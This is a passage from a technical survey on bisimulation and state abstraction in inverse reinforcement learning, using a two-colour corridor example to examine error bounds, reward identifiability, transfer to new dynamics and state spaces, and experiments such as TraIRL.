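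The method described earlier avoids part of this loss by lifting the class reward and planning in the original MDP. The agent plans with the correct transition probabilities, so only the term 2ε_R/(1 − γ) remains, provided the learner has found the right class reward. Errors in the transition probabilities used during inference can still cause the learner to infer the wrong reward.

#### Effects on the inference

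Errors in the Q-values also change the likelihood of the demonstrations. If every Q-value is wrong by at most e, the log probability of an action by a Boltzmann expert with inverse temperature β changes by at most 2βe. The chosen action's Q-value contributes at most βe, and so does the log of the normalising sum over all actions.

When the blue right end has a reward of 0.9, the averaged quotient gives the right-end class a reward of 0.95, and its largest Q error is 0.5. For β = 1 and two demonstrated moves, the demonstration's probability could be wrong by a factor of up to e^2, or about 7.4. But the two red moves to the right have a probability of 0.571 under the averaged reward and 0.586 under the true one, a factor of only 1.03. Most of the error shifts the Q-values of both actions by the same amount, which doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities.

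### What the bound leaves out

The bound depends on ε_R, which measures how much the true reward varies within a class. The learner can estimate ε_T by observing where actions lead from each state, but it can't calculate ε_R without knowing the reward it is trying to infer, so a designer can only assume a value for it.

The bound also doesn't cover the error from inferring a reward from limited demonstrations. For the exact position partition, both tolerances are zero, so the bound is zero. After one red demonstration of two moves, the posterior probability that the right end gives the reward is 0.93, and the agent always moves right. If the left end gives the reward instead, which has a probability of 0.07, the agent loses between 8.1 and 9, depending on where it starts.

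A useful guarantee would have to bound the loss from the inferred policy directly, rather than add the error in the inferred class reward to ε_R. If that reward is within η of the correct one everywhere, the extra policy loss is at most 2η/(1 − γ), but the size of η is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Potential shaping can make η very large without changing the optimal policies. The zero reward differs from the true one by only 1, yet it makes every policy optimal.

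Jiang and colleagues do include a term for limited data, but they assume that every sample records a reward. Their term is

R_max/(1 − γ) × √(ln(2|X||A|/δ) / (2n))

|X| is the number of classes, n is the smallest number of samples for any action in any class, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. In the corridor, with three classes and δ = 0.05, it takes about 27,000 samples of each action in each class to bring this term down to 0.1. With six separate states, it takes about 31,000 samples per action and state, or more than twice as many in total. Merging states therefore reduces the estimation error, at the risk of a larger approximation error. In IRL, where the demonstrations contain no rewards, this formula does not apply to the inferred reward.

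Jiang and colleagues use the trade-off to choose between a coarse partition and a finer one. Their test computes the optimal Q-values under the coarse partition, then updates them once with the data grouped by the finer partition. The test selects the finer partition if any Q-value changes by more than a threshold that depends on the amount of data. They prove that the choice is as good as if they had known the quality of both partitions, up to a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ) and can reach 21 for γ = 0.9.

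An IRL learner could run the same test with a candidate class reward in place of the observed rewards. The test would then detect only differences in transitions, so in the corridor it would accept the position partition regardless of what the expert wants in blue.

### When the expert's goal depends on colour

Suppose the expert wants the right end in the red corridor but the left end in the blue one. Moves work the same way in both corridors, so the position partition still meets the transition condition, but ε_R for this expert's reward is 1, its maximum.

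After the expert moves right twice from the red left end, the learner still assigns a probability of 0.93 to the right end in both colours. The agent therefore always moves right in the blue corridor. Starting from the left end, middle and right end, it earns 1, 0 and 0, while the expert would earn 10, 9 and 8.1. More red demonstrations make the learner more certain, and after ten of them the odds in favour of the blue right end exceed 100 billion to 1.

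Blue demonstrations do not necessarily fix this. Suppose the expert starts at the blue right end and moves left twice, mirroring the red demonstration. The probabilities are as follows.

| Reward of 1 at | Red demonstration | Blue demonstration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end in both colours | 0.586 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| Left end in both colours | 0.044 | 0.586 | 0.026 |
| Right end in red, left end in blue | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.344 |

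The position partition allows only the first two rows. They fit the data equally well, so the posterior returns to 0.5, its value before any demonstration. An agent that starts at the red left end now stays there and earns nothing, although the red demonstration alone would have sent it to the right.

The demonstrations contradict each other, but the learner's posterior looks the same as it would with too little data. If the learner asks for more demonstrations and they arrive in equal numbers from both colours, the posterior stays at 0.5. If one colour supplies more, the posterior shifts towards the end which that colour's demonstrations favour. With three more red demonstrations than blue ones, the posterior for the right end is 0.9996 in both colours, even though every blue demonstration favours the other end.

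#### Checks within a class

The simplest check is to compare the expert's actions in different states of the same class. Suppose the expert moves right in 8 out of 10 visits to the red middle and in 2 out of 10 visits to the blue middle. If the expert were equally likely to move right in both states, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A learner that checks 100 classes at this 2% level should get about two false alarms.

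This check works best for a Boltzmann expert, which should behave identically throughout a class. An optimal expert's behaviour may differ within a class only because it breaks ties differently, so the learner can instead check whether a non-constant class reward makes all the observed actions optimal. Passing the first check does not prove that the rewards are equal, because an expert can behave the same way in two states with different rewards.

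A second check is whether the best-fitting reward predicts the expert's moves better than chance. The two rewards that the position partition allows give the four moves a probability of 0.026, whereas an expert who moved at random would make them with probability 1/16, or about 0.063. A model that predicts a supposedly competent expert worse than random choice does is probably wrong. The posterior does not show this poor fit, because it compares the candidate rewards only with each other.

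The learner can also compare the partition with a finer one. If it gives the two ends equal prior probability in each colour, the two demonstrations are about 3.8 times as likely under a partition that separates the colours as under one that merges them. With three demonstrations in each colour, the ratio rises to about 580.

Jong and Stone propose a related criterion for ordinary reinforcement learning, "policy irrelevance", to decide when an agent can ignore a feature such as colour. They use it because matching one-step models requires the true model of the environment. Their agents would discover abstractions in easy domains and transfer them to harder ones. An IRL learner could similarly ask for expert demonstrations in a small part of the environment that includes every colour before merging the colours elsewhere.

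All of these checks on the expert's behaviour need demonstrations from at least two states in the class. It therefore makes sense to request a few expert actions in unvisited states, starting with the classes where a wrong reward would do the most harm.

### Experts who act differently within a class

When the bisimulation is exact, a Boltzmann expert's policy is the same in every state of a class because it follows from the reward. Imitation learning aims to copy behaviour without inferring a reward, so its guarantees have to account for the expert's policy separately.

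*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that sees the expert's states but not its actions. The algorithm, FAIL, learns a separate policy for each time step, in order. At each step, it looks for a policy that produces the same distribution of next states as the expert's. A set of test functions, called discriminators, measures the difference between the two distributions. The number of samples FAIL needs depends on the complexity of the policies and discriminators, not directly on the number of states.

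When Sun and colleagues apply FAIL to state abstraction, they require conditions like those of bisimulation and also require the expert's policy to be constant on each class. They add the second requirement because their analysis assumes, more generally, that the learner's set of policies contains the expert's policy. If the learner's policies depend only on the class, the expert's must too. The expert who pushes against the wall in red but steps back in blue violates this requirement, even though both actions are optimal.

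Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, raise a broader objection. They want to imitate any expert, including one who isn't pursuing the reward, and argue that existing bisimulation guarantees don't show that a policy defined on the classes can represent an arbitrary expert. Some guarantees require small errors in every state, while others require only a small average error but cover only policies that treat similar states similarly.

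In one example, a representation merges six states into three classes of two. Only one action in one state earns a reward, and the representation merges that state with another where the same action earns nothing. The expert never visits both states, so the representation predicts rewards and next classes perfectly in all the states the expert visits. Yet a learner that copies the expert's average behaviour in each class does much worse than the expert.

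The exact case requires the two conditions to hold in every state, so this example does not contradict it. With a true bisimulation, copying the expert's average behaviour preserves its average performance, even if the expert acts differently in equivalent states. Suppose both right ends give a reward of 1, episodes start at the left end of either corridor with equal probability, and the expert walks right in red but stays at the left end in blue. Its return is 8.1 in red and 0 in blue, an average of 4.05.

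Pooling the demonstrations, weighted by discounted visits, gives a policy that moves right from the left end with probability 1/11. This policy earns 4.05 in each corridor, which matches the expert's average reward, but it doesn't behave as the expert does in either corridor. It visits each class as often as the expert does on average because actions have the same effect on classes in both colours.

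The objection matters more when a learner has fitted the partition only to demonstrated states, because the partition may fit the data perfectly and still merge states that differ elsewhere. To establish that the transition condition holds in the blue corridor, the learner needs a model of the moves there or exploratory data from the corridor, even if it has no demonstrations there.

Nachum and Yang propose a stricter test, in which the class and the action must predict the next state itself, not just its class. They prove that the learner can match any expert's performance if the abstraction passes this test. But in the corridor, position alone can't predict whether the next state is red or blue, so the partition that allows generalisation between colours fails the test.

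IRL has an easier task because it does not need to represent arbitrary experts. If the expert optimises a reward that is constant on classes, and the transition condition holds everywhere, then some optimal policy is also constant on classes. A Boltzmann expert's policy is always constant on classes. An optimal expert may break ties differently in states of the same class, but the learner can choose one of the tied actions for the whole class without losing value.

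This reply assumes that the expert is equally competent throughout a class. Suppose an expert wants the right end in both colours but is much less careful in blue, with β = 0.2 instead of 1. From the middle, it moves right with probability 0.85 in red and only 0.58 in blue. With enough data, comparing actions within the class would flag the partition even though it is a bisimulation for the expert's reward. A model that gives each colour its own β could explain the difference without splitting the class. It could not explain an expert who usually moves left in blue unless β could be negative, which would mean that the expert prefers worse actions.

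## Carrying the reward to new dynamics and new state spaces

People often want to use a learned reward in an environment other than the one where the expert acted. The corridor floor may become slippery, or the agent may move to a longer corridor. This kind of transfer has three requirements:

1. The classes must still meet the transition condition under the new dynamics.
2. The learner must be able to assign each new state to an existing class.
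3. The demonstrations must determine the class reward well enough that every reward consistent with them leads to good behaviour in the new environment.

If one move in five starts to fail in both colours, the position classes still meet the first requirement. If only the blue floor becomes slippery, moving right from the middle reaches the right end with probability 1 in red and 0.8 in blue, so ε_T rises to 0.4. This difference matters to an agent that plans on the classes, or to a learner that pools new demonstrations across colours. It doesn't matter to an agent that lifts the reward and plans in the full new MDP, because a reward of 1 for being at the right end stays correct however slippery the floor is.

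The second requirement is easy to meet when known features describe the new states. For example, a green corridor fits the old classes immediately if it has three positions, but not if it has five. Abstraction alone does not help meet the third requirement, even when the partition is exact.

### A reward that fails when the actions are swapped

Suppose the learner stores a reward for each class and action in the corridor's three-state quotient. With potential shaping that sets Φ = 20 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, the stored reward is 0.9 × 20 = 18 for moving right from the middle and 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 for staying at the right end. Later, someone swaps the effects of the two actions in both colours.

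| Class | Action | Stored reward | Old destination | New destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left | 0 | Left end | Middle |
| Left end | Right | 0 | Middle | Left end |
| Middle | Left | 0 | Left end | Right end |
| Middle | Right | 18 | Right end | Left end |
| Right end | Left | −19 | Middle | Right end |
| Right end | Right | −1 | Right end | Middle |

Under the old dynamics, moving right is still optimal everywhere with the stored reward. After the swap, the planner chooses "right" in the middle, collects 18 and lands at the left end. It then chooses "left", returns to the middle and repeats. Collecting 18 every second step is worth about 95 from the middle, while staying at the right end now gives a reward of −19 per step. An agent that starts at the left end or in the middle never reaches the goal and earns nothing under the true reward. One that starts at the right end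 earns 1 and leaves.

The learner has attached the 18 to an action that no longer leads to the right end, when it should be attached to arriving there. The partition does not cause this error, because the position classes are an exact bisimulation before and after the swap.

A reward that depends only on the class, as in the earlier inference, avoids this failure in the corridor. Shaping can turn one such reward into another only if the expected Φ of the next state is the same for both actions. From the left end, the actions lead to the left end and the middle, so those two states must have equal Φ. From the middle, they lead to the two ends, so the ends must have equal Φ too. Φ is therefore the same everywhere, and shaping can only shift the reward by a constant. This protection fails if the expert's reward depends on the action, for example because moving right takes effort.

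### Experts in different environments

Another way to determine the reward is to observe experts who share it but act under different dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) derives an exact test for when this works, assuming that the experts are entropy-regularised and that the learner knows their policies completely.

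For one expert with policy π, any function v of the state gives a reward that explains the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, and v is the expert's value function under that reward. One number per state is therefore free, which is the freedom that potential shaping describes. A second expert gives a second equation with its own v, and both must produce the same reward. Rolland and colleagues stack the following blocks, one row for each action a:

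[ I − γ₁P¹_a   I − γ₂P²_a ]

P¹_a and P²_a are the two experts' transition matrices for that action, and I is the identity matrix. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

The test applies to a quotient MDP if the same partition meets the transition condition in both environments. This is an inference, since Rolland and colleagues do not study state abstraction. The rank for the corridor's quotient is 5, as required, when one expert acts before the swap and one after it. The shaped reward cannot explain why the second expert walks to the right end, so it is ruled out. Two experts with different discount factors in the unswapped corridor would also be enough.

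With all six states, the rank is 10 instead of the required 11, because adding a constant to every blue reward still does not change any expert's behaviour. Colour is an exogenous variable, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can identify the reward up to a single constant. The agent cannot influence the variable, so a bonus that depends only on it never affects the agent's choices.

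Merging the colours removes this obstacle by assuming that colour doesn't matter to the expert, but this assumption can fail after transfer. Suppose that, in a new environment, pushing right at either right end takes the agent to the right end of the other corridor. The quotient is unchanged, so an agent that uses the class reward has no reason to prefer either colour. But an expert who receives an extra 5 in every blue state would now try to stay in blue, even though the extra reward would not have changed the expert's behaviour in any of the earlier environments.

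Some exogenous variables, such as wind, affect how the agent moves. A bisimulation generally has to keep them, so the negative result also applies to the quotient. Transfer may still be possible, because optimal behaviour in the new environment may not depend on the part of the reward that remains unknown. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this case, which passes exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

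They tried this test on a grid with 400 states, each combining a cell with a wind direction. Four experts facing different wind distributions did not determine the reward, but every reward consistent with all four gave an optimal policy under new wind distributions. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward fully. The second test nevertheless passed for a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When the reward had to be a weighted sum of three known accounting features, the two experts determined it exactly.

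A model with one reward per class is also a feature model with one indicator per class, so we can apply the feature version of the test without building a quotient. With all six corridor states, three position indicators, and the normal and swapped dynamics, the required rank is 14, and the matrix has that rank.

### Rewards learned from finite data

A rank condition either holds or fails, however narrow the margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why such a binary condition is not enough when the learner has demonstrations instead of complete policies. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each environment, the learned reward's optimal policy is within ε of optimal under the expert's true reward.

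In their counterexample, an expert earns 1 in one of two states. The actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. Any effect in the second environment, however small, satisfies the rank condition. Yet the learner recovers the exact opposite of the true reward. The experts in both environments are still nearly optimal under this reward because their choices hardly matter. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the rewarding state, but the learned reward makes it leave. Ignoring the entropy bonus and averaging over the two starting states, the agent earns 5, while the expert would earn 9.5.

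Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with an angle. For each environment, the changes that potential shaping can make to a reward form a linear space, much like a plane through the origin. Two such spaces always share the direction of constant shifts, so the first of the principal angles between them is zero. The second angle, θ₂, measures how close they come to sharing another direction. It is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every possible set of transition probabilities, with

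ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ depend on the entropy bonus, the range of rewards and the MDP. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

For the corridor's quotient with normal and swapped actions, θ₂ is about 57°, which is large enough not to rule out the theorem's guarantee. In the original six-state MDP, θ₂ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every state receives some minimum share of visits under any policy. Starting episodes at all three red positions satisfies this in the quotient, but the original MDP would need blue starts as well. Both advantages of the quotient are inferences from the theorem and assume that colour does not matter.

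The constants make the guarantee impractical even here. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the entropy bonus has weight 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶ in the quotient. The number of demonstrations needed in their analysis grows with 1/ε̂², so no realistic dataset would give a useful bound. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that these are worst-case values.

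A reward learned from a single expert can also transfer to similar environments. The error bound then grows with the squared sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. Swapping the corridor's actions makes this angle about 70°, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

In their grid experiment, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of equal strength, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. One test environment had a south wind, and the other had no wind but cyclically shifted actions, much like the swap in the corridor. Stronger wind made the experts' environments more different, which increased θ₂ and improved transfer to both test environments.

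### Matching states across environments

Changing only the dynamics leaves the set of states the same, but if the new environment has different states, the learner needs a way to compare them with the old ones. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used bisimulation distances between the states of a small MDP and those of a large one to choose which actions to transfer. They found the standard metric too pessimistic for transfer and got better results with modified versions.

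Tao, Xu and You (2025) give the comparison a firmer mathematical basis in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*. Their distance extends the usual bisimulation metric to two states from different MDPs, each with its own rewards and transitions. They prove that the distance is symmetric and satisfies a triangle inequality across three MDPs. It also bounds the difference between the two states' optimal values, as the usual metric does within a single MDP.

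An IRL learner doesn't know the rewards in the new MDP, so it would again have to replace them with a known feature. Suppose that feature is 1 at the right end of each corridor and 0 elsewhere. The distances between the old three-position corridor and a new five-position one are then as follows.

| New position | To old left end | To old middle | To old right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 4.65 | 5.55 | 6.55 |
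| 2 | 4.26 | 5.16 | 6.16 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 4.74 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 3.45 | 5.26 |
| 5 (right end) | 5.74 | 5.26 | 3.11 |

Assigning each new position to the nearest old class puts positions 1 to 3 with the left end, position 4 with the middle and position 5 with the right end. If the old class rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the new corridor receives the correct reward. However, these classes do not meet the transition condition, because moving right from position 3 leads to the middle class, while moving right from position 1 or 2 leads back to the left-end class. The agent should therefore plan on the five actual positions with the lifted reward.

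The two right ends both have a value of 10, but they are 3.11 apart because this metric is as pessimistic as the original. If both agents walk left, the wall of the shorter corridor stops one of them first, and the agents are then at different distances from their right ends.

Tao and colleagues also bound the loss when an agent copies a policy from matched states:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between matched states) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (loss of the policy in the old MDP)

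For γ = 0.9, the two factors are 20 and 19. Copying the optimal policy to the five-position corridor gives a bound of 93, although no policy can lose more than 10 and the copied one loses nothing. The theorem also covers policies that were suboptimal in the old MDP. Tao and colleagues report that Castro and Precup's guarantee covered only the old MDP's optimal policy and reflected the effect of a single action. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states, the new bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity between MDPs sometimes fell below the actual loss.

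A version of the metric based on lax bisimulation can compare MDPs with different action sets. If the learner already has the correct rewards or features, this version can match "left" in the swapped corridor with "right" in the original. It cannot identify which of several rewards explains the demonstrations.

### From small tasks to large ones

Transfer to a larger environment can also fail because the learner's classes are too fine. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train close to a goal and are tested much farther from it. The agents receive only partial observations, so the states to be grouped are the infinitely many possible histories of observations and actions.

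Their bound on the loss in the test task has the form

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_π [ e_R + (γ/2)V_max e_T + e′_R + (γ/2)V_max e′_T ]

V_max is the highest possible value. The errors e_R and e_T measure how much the abstract rewards and transitions differ from those of the original task, while e′_R and e′_T measure how much the abstract training task differs from the abstract test task. All four are averages weighted by how often a policy visits each state and action in the test task. The sum covers two policies, the optimal one for the test task and the one the agent learned. Large errors in states that neither policy reaches therefore have no weight, so an abstraction can merge more states than a worst-case condition would allow.

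Adding classes reduces the first two errors but makes it more likely that the test task involves classes the agent rarely or never saw in training. Mustakim and Lehnert derive that the bound on the loss falls and then rises as the number of classes grows. They assume that the visit frequencies in training and testing are drawn uniformly at random from all distributions over the classes.

They illustrate the trade-off with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves on an infinite grid and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. It trains within three steps of the goal and starts the main test 50 steps away. An abstraction that kept the last four steps of history performed best. Shorter histories contained too little information about the direction of the goal, and longer ones often produced combinations that had never occurred in training.

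This evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the experiment used a supplied abstraction instead of learning one. In IRL, the bound suggests that a few classes could carry a reward from short demonstrations to long tasks. But the reward error e_R depends on which states the agent visits in the large task, and short demonstrations cannot show whether the expert's reward is constant within a class there. In the five-position corridor, for instance, an expert might care about position 2, which has no counterpart in the old demonstrations.

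### When the goal changes

So far, the expert's goal has stayed the same. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, argue that a bisimulation built for one reward is of little use for another, because it keeps only the variables that influence the original reward, directly or through other variables. For example, an abstraction learned for opening door A ignores door B, so a robot cannot use it to learn to open door B.

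In IRL, a reward defined on the old classes cannot express the new goal. New demonstrations would not help, because the learner would pool the expert's actions when door B is open with those when it is closed before inferring a reward. The learner would have to go back to the original states and build a new partition.

Wang and colleagues instead build an abstraction from the dynamics alone. Their method learns which variables affect which others, then keeps the variables the agent can control and any that influence those. It keeps both doors but drops a wall clock that affects nothing. In a simulated robot environment, agents with this abstraction needed less experience to learn new tasks than agents using the full state. The abstraction fails when the reward depends on an omitted variable, such as a reward for opening door A only when the clock shows one o'clock.

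The objection does not rule out reusing a bisimulation when the new reward is also constant on the old classes. In *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, Lehnert, Littman and Frank give the example of a three-by-three grid where the agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Grouping the cells by column predicts every reward sequence. The same three classes still predict the rewards if the reward moves to another column and a barrier changes the transitions, although the agent needs a new policy. Putting all nine cells in one class is enough to learn "always move right" in the first task but fails in the second.

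Lehnert and colleagues tried every partition of nine states. In one task, they selected the 5% that predicted rewards most accurately and, separately, the 5% whose policies earned the most reward. On other tasks, the partitions chosen for prediction earned more on average. This was true for the column grids, for 100 random MDPs that shared a hidden partition, and for grids with changing walls and goals that no partition could compress without loss. In these last grids, the advantage shrank when partitions could have only three classes.

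These agents knew the new rewards and reused only the partition. An IRL learner could also keep the classes and infer a new reward over them from new demonstrations. In the corridor, the position classes would work for an expert who now wants the left end, but not for one who wants to be in blue states. A learner that expects several goals should refine its classes using every feature those goals might involve.

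## What experiments have shown

A direct test of bisimulation in IRL would run one method twice on the same demonstrations, once with a reward for each state and once with a reward for each class of bisimilar states, and score both learned policies under the true reward. The closest experiments don't do this. Some test methods that predict the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and others test methods that infer a reward on an abstraction that isn't a bisimulation. A larger body of work trains neural networks to reproduce bisimulation distances, but in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given.

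### The study behind the survey's claim

Arora and Doshi write in their survey that Bayesian IRL with bisimulation generalises better, takes less computation and needs fewer demonstrations. All three claims come from Melo and Lopes's 2010 paper, as does the survey's three-state example. The survey cites a second 2010 paper on IRL, by Melo, Lopes and Ferreira, only for its analysis of demonstrations that contain mistakes or leave out some states.

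The method that Melo and Lopes present is not Bayesian IRL. They assume that the expert's policy is optimal for some MDP and use their MDP-based distance in a kernel classifier, which treats each demonstrated state as a training example and the expert's action there as its label. To predict the action in a new state, it gives more weight to examples from nearby states. In its simplest form, such a classifier estimates

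Pr(a | s) = Σ_i k(s, s_i) 1[a_i = a] / Σ_i k(s, s_i)

Here s_i and a_i are the demonstrated states and actions, 1[a_i = a] is 1 if the expert took action a and 0 otherwise, and the kernel k falls as the distance grows.

In the corridor with known brightness, suppose a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 acts equally often in the three red positions, and k(s, t) = exp(−d(s, t)/2). The blue middle is 0.9 from the red middle, 4.26 from the red left end and 5.26 from the red right end, so the three positions have weights of 0.64, 0.12 and 0.07. The classifier predicts that the expert moves right from the blue middle with probability 0.81. If the expert's reward equals the brightness, the true probability is 0.82. A classifier that weighted all three positions equally would predict 0.75.

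Because the classifier learns no reward, it would still predict "right" if someone swapped the effects of the two actions.

The classifier matched IRL-based methods with less online computation and generalised better than supervised methods that ignore the structure of the MDP. The comparison with supervised methods is more informative about state abstraction because both kinds of classifier learn from the expert's actions, so the advantage suggests that the MDP-based distance improves generalisation. The similar performance of IRL suggests that a learner can get much of the benefit without inferring a reward when predicting actions in unvisited states of the same environment.

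Neither comparison shows that bisimulation improves Bayesian IRL. Showing this would require running the same Bayesian method with and without the equivalence, the comparison implied by the survey's phrase "improved generalization". The paper is therefore good evidence for using a distance based on the MDP's structure, but only suggestive evidence for learning one reward per equivalence class.

Before it can classify anything, the learner must compute the distances, which requires the full transition probabilities. Arora and Doshi point out that it only has to compute the distances once, however many times it uses them. But for an MDP with 100 states and two actions, one round of computing the standard bisimulation metric takes on the order of a billion operations, compared with about 20,000 for one round of value iteration. The saving in computation is therefore clearest when the learner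 handles many sets of demonstrations from the same environment.

### Extending the expert's policy before inferring a reward

Related work uses similarity between states as a step within IRL. Methods that match feature counts must estimate how often the expert encounters each feature, but short demonstrations give poor estimates. In the corridor, an expert who moves right twice from the left end arrives at the right end, and the recording stops. The discounted number of visits to the right end is 0.81 in the recording, but would be 8.1 if the expert stayed there forever.

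*Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* improves these estimates by extending the expert's policy to unvisited states. A soft homomorphism relaxes the strict matching of an MDP homomorphism by letting a state correspond partly to several others. The learner uses these correspondences to transfer the expert's actions. In the corridor, predicting that the expert keeps pushing right at the right end would raise the count to 8.1.

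The experiments produced good policies from a small number of demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (Boularias and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes a similar transfer method based on graph homomorphisms and reports sufficiently good policies from very few examples in simulated robot navigation. These methods come closer to combining abstraction with IRL than the kernel classifier does, because the matched states can affect the inferred reward. But a good final policy could come from the transferred actions alone.

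Transferring actions can also lead a learner to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a Bayesian learner copied the two red moves into the blue corridor and treated the result as four observations. The odds in favour of the right end would rise from about 13 to 1 to about 176 to 1, although the expert made only two moves. Learning one reward per class avoids this because each observed action enters the likelihood once. Double counting affects feature counts less because they average over the policy instead of multiplying probabilities, but mistakes in the predicted actions still affect them.

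### A reward learned on abstract states

The most detailed experiments on abstraction and reward inference are in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025). Its method, TraIRL, learns from expert trajectories in two or more source tasks and produces a reward for a target task without demonstrations. For example, the source tasks might involve a simulated four-legged robot with a different pair of legs disabled in each task. The legs move differently in these tasks but the torso moves similarly, so a reward based on the torso is more likely to work when another pair of legs is disabled.

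TraIRL trains several neural networks together:

- An encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers, its abstract state. All the source tasks share one encoder.
- Each source task has its own decoder, which tries to reconstruct the original state from the abstract one. Together with the encoder, the decoders form a variational autoencoder, whose training also penalises codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution.
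- A discriminator scores abstract states and learns to give higher scores to those the expert visits than to those the learner visits. The difference in average score estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of visits.
- A reward network assigns a reward to each abstract state. Training increases the reward where the discriminator's score is high.
- A policy for each source task learns to maximise the current reward, which changes the states the learner visits.

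For the target task, the learner keeps the encoder and reward network and trains a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. It must therefore practise in the target task, as well as in the source tasks during training.

#### Why this is not a bisimulation

The encoder's training depends on whether a decoder can reconstruct the state and whether the discriminator can separate the expert's visits from the learner's. It does not test whether states with the same code have equal rewards, or whether actions lead from them to the same codes with the same probabilities. The codes are also continuous (10 numbers in place of 17 in the two-legged Half Cheetah task), so there are no classes and no quotient MDP.

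In the two-colour corridor, the two approaches could still agree. If red and blue are separate source tasks, each decoder always reconstructs states of one colour, so the code needs to contain only the position. But if a lamp in each corridor switched on and off at random, without affecting rewards or movement, a bisimulation would ignore it, whereas training would push the autoencoder to encode it because the decoder must reconstruct it. Reconstruction also does not require the two right ends to share a code. The blue decoder could learn to map the codes to positions in reverse, so that the code for the red right end means the blue left end. The shared encoder and discriminator make this less likely, but the method does not rule it out.

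#### The transfer guarantee

Gui and Doshi give a condition for transfer in terms of how often policies visit each abstract state. Write ρ*_T and ρ*_S for the visits of optimal policies in the target and source tasks, and ρ_S for the visits of a policy trained on the learned reward in the source task. If

W₁(ρ*_T, ρ*_S) ≤ αε and W₁(ρ_S, ρ*_S) ≤ (1 − α)ε

for some α between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives W₁(ρ*_T, ρ_S) ≤ ε, which is their definition of a transferable reward. The first condition requires experts in the two tasks to visit similar abstract states. The second requires the learned reward to reproduce the expert's visits in the source task.

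The theorem describes a useful similarity between tasks, but it does not guarantee good behaviour in the target task, because this definition leaves out the policy that the learned reward produces there, which is what matters in practice. Suppose the learned reward is 1 at the right end of the corridor, 0 at the other two positions, and 2 for a code that no source state produces. In a green corridor, moving left from the left end leads to an alcove with that code. If the true reward is still 1 at the right end only, both conditions hold with ε = 0, but an agent trained on the learned reward would enter the alcove and stay there, earning no true reward.

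Gui and Doshi also discuss a condition called decomposability, under which a reward that depends only on the state can be separated from the dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition requires all states to be linked. The six states of the corridor do not meet it, because no state leads to both colours, but the three position classes do. In a three-state example from Gui and Doshi, merging two states likewise restores the condition. As with the identifiability tests for several experts, the improvement depends on assuming that the merged states have the same reward.

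### Scores in unseen tasks

The main experiments used two simulated robots, with 50 expert trajectories from each source task. In Half Cheetah, the source tasks had either the rear or the front leg disabled, and the target task had neither disabled. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the source and target tasks had different pairs of legs disabled. The baselines were AIRL-ME, an IRL method for several environments, and RIME and I2L, two methods designed to cope with changed dynamics. None uses a learned abstraction of this kind. The table gives the average total true reward in the target tasks.

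| Method | Half Cheetah, no disability | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

In the Half Cheetah target tasks, TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's score, and I2L reached 70% to 77%. The difference was specific to the target tasks. In one source task, where a front leg was disabled, I2L scored 4,519 and TraIRL 4,359. Results were similar in a larger Ant experiment with ten source tasks and five target tasks. TraIRL reached 87% to 94% of the expert's score in the target tasks, and I2L reached 74% to 79%.

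The exact margins are uncertain for two reasons. Each score comes from ten episodes of the learned policy, so the reported spread does not measure how much the result would vary across repeated training runs. The paper also gives two Half Cheetah scores for the same settings, 5,835 in the tables and 4,746 in the discussion of one of them. The lower score would reduce the lead over I2L from 29% to 5%.

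#### When the sources lack the relevant information

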